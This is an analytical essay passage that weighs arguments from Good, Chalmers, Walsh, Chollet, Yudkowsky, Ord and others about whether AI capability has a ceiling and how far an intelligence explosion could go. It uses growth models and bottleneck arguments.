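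The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions. Testing successive AI models on the same questions would be more informative than comparing seasons, because each season has new questions. Developers can already rerun past questions using only the information available at the time, but they have to keep later facts out of the training data, as with talkie.

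Researchers could also combine the professionals' forecasts with the bots'. If the combined forecasts clearly beat those of both teams, neither team would be near the ceiling for the information they had in total. Giving the bots better data would test whether their forecasts are limited by their ability or by their information.

Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If AI's lead kept growing after that, it would rule out a ceiling at the professionals' level. A ceiling would become the better explanation if several generations of AI, with more computing power and better data, stayed level with the professionals over thousands of questions.

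## What a ceiling would mean for an intelligence explosion

If AI forecasters matched the best professionals but never beat them, people would have plenty of good forecasts and not much else would change. A ceiling on skill at designing AI systems would matter far more. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability from AI systems improving AI systems, so how capable they become depends on where the improvement stops.

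I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. The passage in which he makes this claim does not consider whether the improvements might run out. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides such predictions into a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Growth could still accelerate under a ceiling, but the acceleration might end too early to cause that break.

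### Whether each machine can design a better one

Good's argument depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first.

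The thesis fails if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. The machines never stop improving, but

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

All the generations together therefore gain only 21%. This process has a ceiling near the human level even though no law of nature rules out greater intelligence.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he doubts that each gain in intelligence would lead to a smaller one. He cites Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and nothing important. But one famous success is weak evidence about returns in general, since many people as clever as Turing designed nothing comparable.

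A high ceiling would not weaken Good's argument much. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations, such as 100. That many generations of 10% gains would increase intelligence about 14,000-fold.

The ceiling may also depend on how people build the first machine. Chalmers gives the example of copying a human brain in software. Once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent, so this method stops at the human level. He expects methods such as machine learning to be easier to extend. Even with those methods, the skill that machines use to build better machines might be programming, and getting better at programming might not improve their judgement about war or medicine.

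Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, put the question of returns into a simple formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a machine's ability doubles and it does all the design work, optimisation power doubles. Progress then speeds up if recalcitrance stays the same, continues at the same pace if recalcitrance doubles, and slows if recalcitrance quadruples. Near a ceiling, recalcitrance would rise without limit.

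Bostrom also suggested that humans may be roughly the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we have that role because we got there first. This is a good reply to anyone who takes our being the most intelligent species on Earth as a sign that we are near a maximum. The first species to become clever enough would have been in the same position however much higher the ceiling was.

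### Walsh's case against a runaway

Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can still expect superhuman machines. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that it would then improve exponentially.

One of Walsh's reasons is that intelligence may have limits of its own. Physics sets some, and others may emerge from complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, which puts human social groups at 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but little reason to think the limit must be far above us.

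That is a fair statement of how little anyone knows, but Dunbar's number is a poor example. It comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, so it suggests that a bigger brain could manage more relationships. It is a limit on human brains and has no obvious bearing on other kinds of mind.

Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, a system may improve forever without ever doubling its intelligence:

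1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If each improvement adds half as much intelligence as the one before, the total approaches a ceiling whose height depends on the first improvement. If the first adds 10% of the starting level, the ceiling is 1.2 times that level, and if it adds 100 times the starting level, the ceiling is 201 times that level. Someone would therefore have to measure the early gains to know whether the ceiling was low.

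Walsh also argues that human intelligence is nothing special. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin that we are close relatives of the apes, so we should not assume that machines will suddenly start improving much faster when they reach our level. This is sensible, but it counts equally against the idea that they will stop there.

One of the arguments Walsh considered strongest was that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself. By 2016, deep learning programs had become much better at recognising speech, but people, rather than the programs, had improved deep learning itself.

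AI has begun to help improve AI. Ord lists cases in which it has found better ways to train networks, designed a faster method for multiplying matrices and run experiments to improve AI systems. According to The Korea Times, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. But Walsh's distinction still matters, because an AI can write most of the code without having most of the ideas. Patel suspects that training has barely become more sample-efficient in recent years, which would be consistent with AI speeding up routine work more than fundamental discoveries.

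### Chollet's bottlenecks and Yudkowsky's replies

Chollet's 2017 essay makes two arguments besides those about the no-free-lunch theorem and a mind's surroundings, and Yudkowsky quotes both in his reply on the MIRI website. The first is that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and they don't. The second is that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Chollet concludes that civilisation as a whole will gradually create better AI, and that no single AI will design one greater than itself.

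Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in his 2017 essay on superhuman AI about what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that no amount of thinking will reveal how cells age, because somebody has to do the experiments.

Yudkowsky accepts that physics bounds any mind, just as it bounds a supernova, but he calls it a fallacy to reason "bounded, therefore harmless". He is right, but this doesn't show that a bounded intelligence would be dangerous. Some bounded things are harmless, such as the perfect player in Hutter's world of noughts and crosses. To know whether a bounded intelligence would be dangerous, we need evidence of how high the bound is.

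#### What differences between people can show

Yudkowsky responds to the point about high IQs by arguing that people differ too little from one another for the comparison to matter. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times as fast, and he could not have had a complicated mental ability that other people lack. Suppose an ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, so natural selection has little chance to build such an ability unless nearly everyone already has most of the genes.

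Comparing people is a poor way to find the limits of intelligence, just as comparing sprinters is a poor way to find the limits of transport. The fastest person is not much faster than a good amateur, and knowing either one's speed doesn't help anyone predict the speed of a car. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. No human could have invented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players.

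Chollet's observation is still evidence about the returns to intelligence within the human range, which look modest in most occupations. If a little more intelligence brought much more power, the cleverest people should be noticeably more powerful than they are. The returns could be much larger for a mind that also runs a million times faster, but human history has no such cases to check.

#### The chimpanzee comparison

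Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument would not rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. Humans have walked on the Moon, yet someone who knew only chimpanzees could have argued against that possibility by pointing out, correctly, that every animal depends on its environment, that the forest produces only so much food, and that the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket.

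The comparison refutes the general claim that depending on an environment keeps all minds at a similar level. It is less useful for predicting what comes next. Humans had roughly modern brains for a very long time before they built rockets, which also required the accumulated culture that *Limits to Learning* emphasises. A skeptic could reply that the decisive change happened only once, when a species became able to build on what earlier generations had learned, and that there may be no other step of that size. Even then, a machine could start with almost everything people have written and share each discovery with all its copies at once.

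In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that the returns to larger brains were increasing. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution would not have kept enlarging them unless the benefits outweighed the extra energy needed. This is some evidence against a ceiling just above the chimpanzee level. It is weaker evidence about minds above ours, because the returns were in surviving offspring, and a bigger brain may have helped mainly in competition with other people.

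#### Bottlenecks

Bottlenecks limit the speed of progress, and the basic calculation is Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster, and everything else goes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a tenth of a job cannot be sped up and the rest is thinking, then thinking a thousand times as fast gets the whole job done only 9.9 times as fast.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast and have computers, but no new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that AI progress might speed up only 50-fold, which he thinks would still be enormous. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold speedup means that only about 2% of the work stays at its old speed. That seems optimistic when training runs take weeks, though Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner.

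He adds that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks. A lack of wheat did not stop the world economy from growing in 1200. That is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but finding a way round one can take decades.

Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about the historical record. Chollet says that science has advanced at a linear pace despite better tools and more researchers. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy, though he accepts that science has been slow recently and blames bureaucracy. Part of this disagreement is about which scale to use to measure progress. Ord notes that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially.

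### How far away the limits are

None of these arguments shows how far human ability is from the ceiling. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala tried to judge this distance from research on human experts. He argues that much of expertise consists of recognising patterns and mentally simulating what would happen next. A chess master sees at a glance which moves are promising, then imagines the replies. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on humans in both abilities. Chess programs have already done so. His analysis supports the view that there is room for improvement in many fields, but it doesn't estimate how much.

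Ord's list of possible ceilings shows why a single number would be misleading.

| What sets the ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead |
| Available resources | The best possible machine would still have only one nearby star to power it |
| The type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
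| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
| Training data | The data may leave out knowledge that nobody has recorded |
| The first system | Its own weaknesses may stall the process early |

Only the ceiling in the first row applies to every mind, whatever its resources. An explosion stops at the lowest ceiling it cannot raise. Ord therefore criticises the habit of assuming that an explosion would produce an all-knowing, perfectly rational machine. Two explosions might also end at different levels, for example because one started with a better type of algorithm.

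In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought tried to estimate how far AI software is from its limits. As part of this, they interviewed people about ways software might become more efficient than the human brain and asked them to guess the size of each gain. Other people reviewed the results. They then used the estimate in a model that repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities and counts the outcomes. According to The Korea Times, the model gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

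In the online discussion of the paper, one of its authors calls the estimates of the limits especially speculative. The author also accepts that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in the model, which would make dramatic explosions more likely. But uncertainty about the limits should extend in both directions, so a wider range could also include limits so close that the explosion barely starts.

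If efficiency doubles every month, misjudging the height of the ceiling by a factor of a thousand changes the date at which growth stops by less than a year. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten months, and a millionfold improvement takes about twenty.

These estimates also concern efficiency rather than capability. Doubling a system's efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Ord therefore calls this kind of growth a labour explosion. He doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's types of system good at everything, particularly at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

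### Explosive growth that still levels off

A process can grow explosively for a while and then reach a ceiling. Ord explains this with a standard equation for limited growth, the logistic equation. If A is capability, its rate of growth is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The first term alone gives exponential growth, in which more capable systems improve faster. While A is small compared with the ceiling, K, the second term has little effect. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel out and growth stops.

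Suppose A starts at 1, the level of the best human AI designers, and k is large enough that A would double every month without a ceiling. The equation then gives these values.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 2.00 |

With a ceiling at 1,000, capability after five months is only 3% lower than it would be without one, a difference too small for any existing measure of intelligence to detect. Growth is fastest around month ten, when capability is halfway to the ceiling. Rapid growth and the existence of a ceiling are therefore not evidence against each other. But a ceiling at 2 slows growth from the start and stops it too early for it to count as an explosion.

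#### Why growth would not become infinite

In some models, growth is faster than exponential. Ray Solomonoff described a simple one in 1985. Suppose AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

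Ord focuses on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one improved system to the next. It shrinks towards zero in Solomonoff's model, but in reality making the chips or training the new network takes some minimum time.

If each doubling must take at least one month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After nearly four years, the computers are 32 times as fast. From then on, their speed doubles every month instead of becoming infinite. Over the next year, it increases by a factor of about 4,000, unless it reaches another ceiling.

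Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate human researchers can manage, then speed up as AI shortened the loop. Once the loop could not get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before slowing towards a plateau.

The mathematics of infinite growth can mislead if a model leaves out the generation time. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, consider a system whose capability I always grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite within a time of at most

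I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting level. With I₀ = 1, a = 0.5 per year and p = 2, that is two years. They also show that if p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

Suppose instead that improvements arrive once a year, and each new system's capability is the old system's capability, I, plus 0.5 × I². Capability then goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.6, 6.1, 24, 324 and, after six years, about 53,000. It never becomes infinite, because each year adds only a finite amount.

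Jafari and colleagues also translate limits on power, cooling and memory into caps on how fast a system can improve, and suggest using these caps to guarantee that growth stays under control. But ruling out infinite growth is a weak guarantee, because it still allows explosive growth, such as a rise to 53,000 times the starting level in six years.

### The skeptics of 2026

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He does not argue for a ceiling. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields, and he expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology.

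A simplified example shows what such a shortfall would mean. Suppose a loop sustains itself when each improvement causes another of the same size. At a tenth to a fifth of that strength, an initial improvement of 10 points leads to a further 1 or 2 points, then a fraction of a point, for a total of about 11 to 12.5. AI still helps in this case, but progress depends on people continuing to supply new ideas, money and chips.

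Naam argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, that ideas become harder to find, and that there is no sign of runaway progress. Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR's early estimate in 2025 was that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by November 2026 its estimate was 3.6 months. The doubling time would shrink at the start of an explosion, but it would also shrink if growing investment were driving the progress.

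Naam says that the data are poor and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Ord's analysis supports that caution. Whether an explosion happens depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has observed, so measurements of today's loop can neither confirm nor rule one out. Even a weak loop could have large effects. If AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

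#### When experiments set the pace

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times that intelligence is worth less where feedback is slow. In 1903, Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac because he relied on small models whose design did not work at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and designed an aircraft that the pilot could constantly correct.

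Mukunda applies this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is impossible if more than a tenth of the work consists of experiments that cannot go faster.

But intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a cure requires ten five-year trials in a row because the first nine drugs fail. Someone who could pick the right drug at the start would finish in five years instead of fifty, even though no trial ran faster. Mukunda allows that intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed. The main uncertainty is by how much. The Wright brothers succeeded partly because they chose better experiments than Langley did.

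Mukunda's evidence for diminishing returns has a similar weakness. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density still doubled every two years, which over forty years made chips about a million times as dense, even as returns fell. If AI could supply 18 times as many researchers cheaply, the extra effort would not be much of an obstacle. The need to build new factories might be, since researchers cannot copy factories.

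#### When institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

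This is a more plausible reason to expect gradual change than a ceiling near the human level, because it doesn't require machines to stop improving. But it applies less well to the intelligence explosion itself. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the classic scenario as a software loop in which AI designs better AI. Much of that loop could run inside a few companies that already want to adopt each improvement as soon as it works. So the software available to hospitals might improve every month even if they took ten years to change their procedures.
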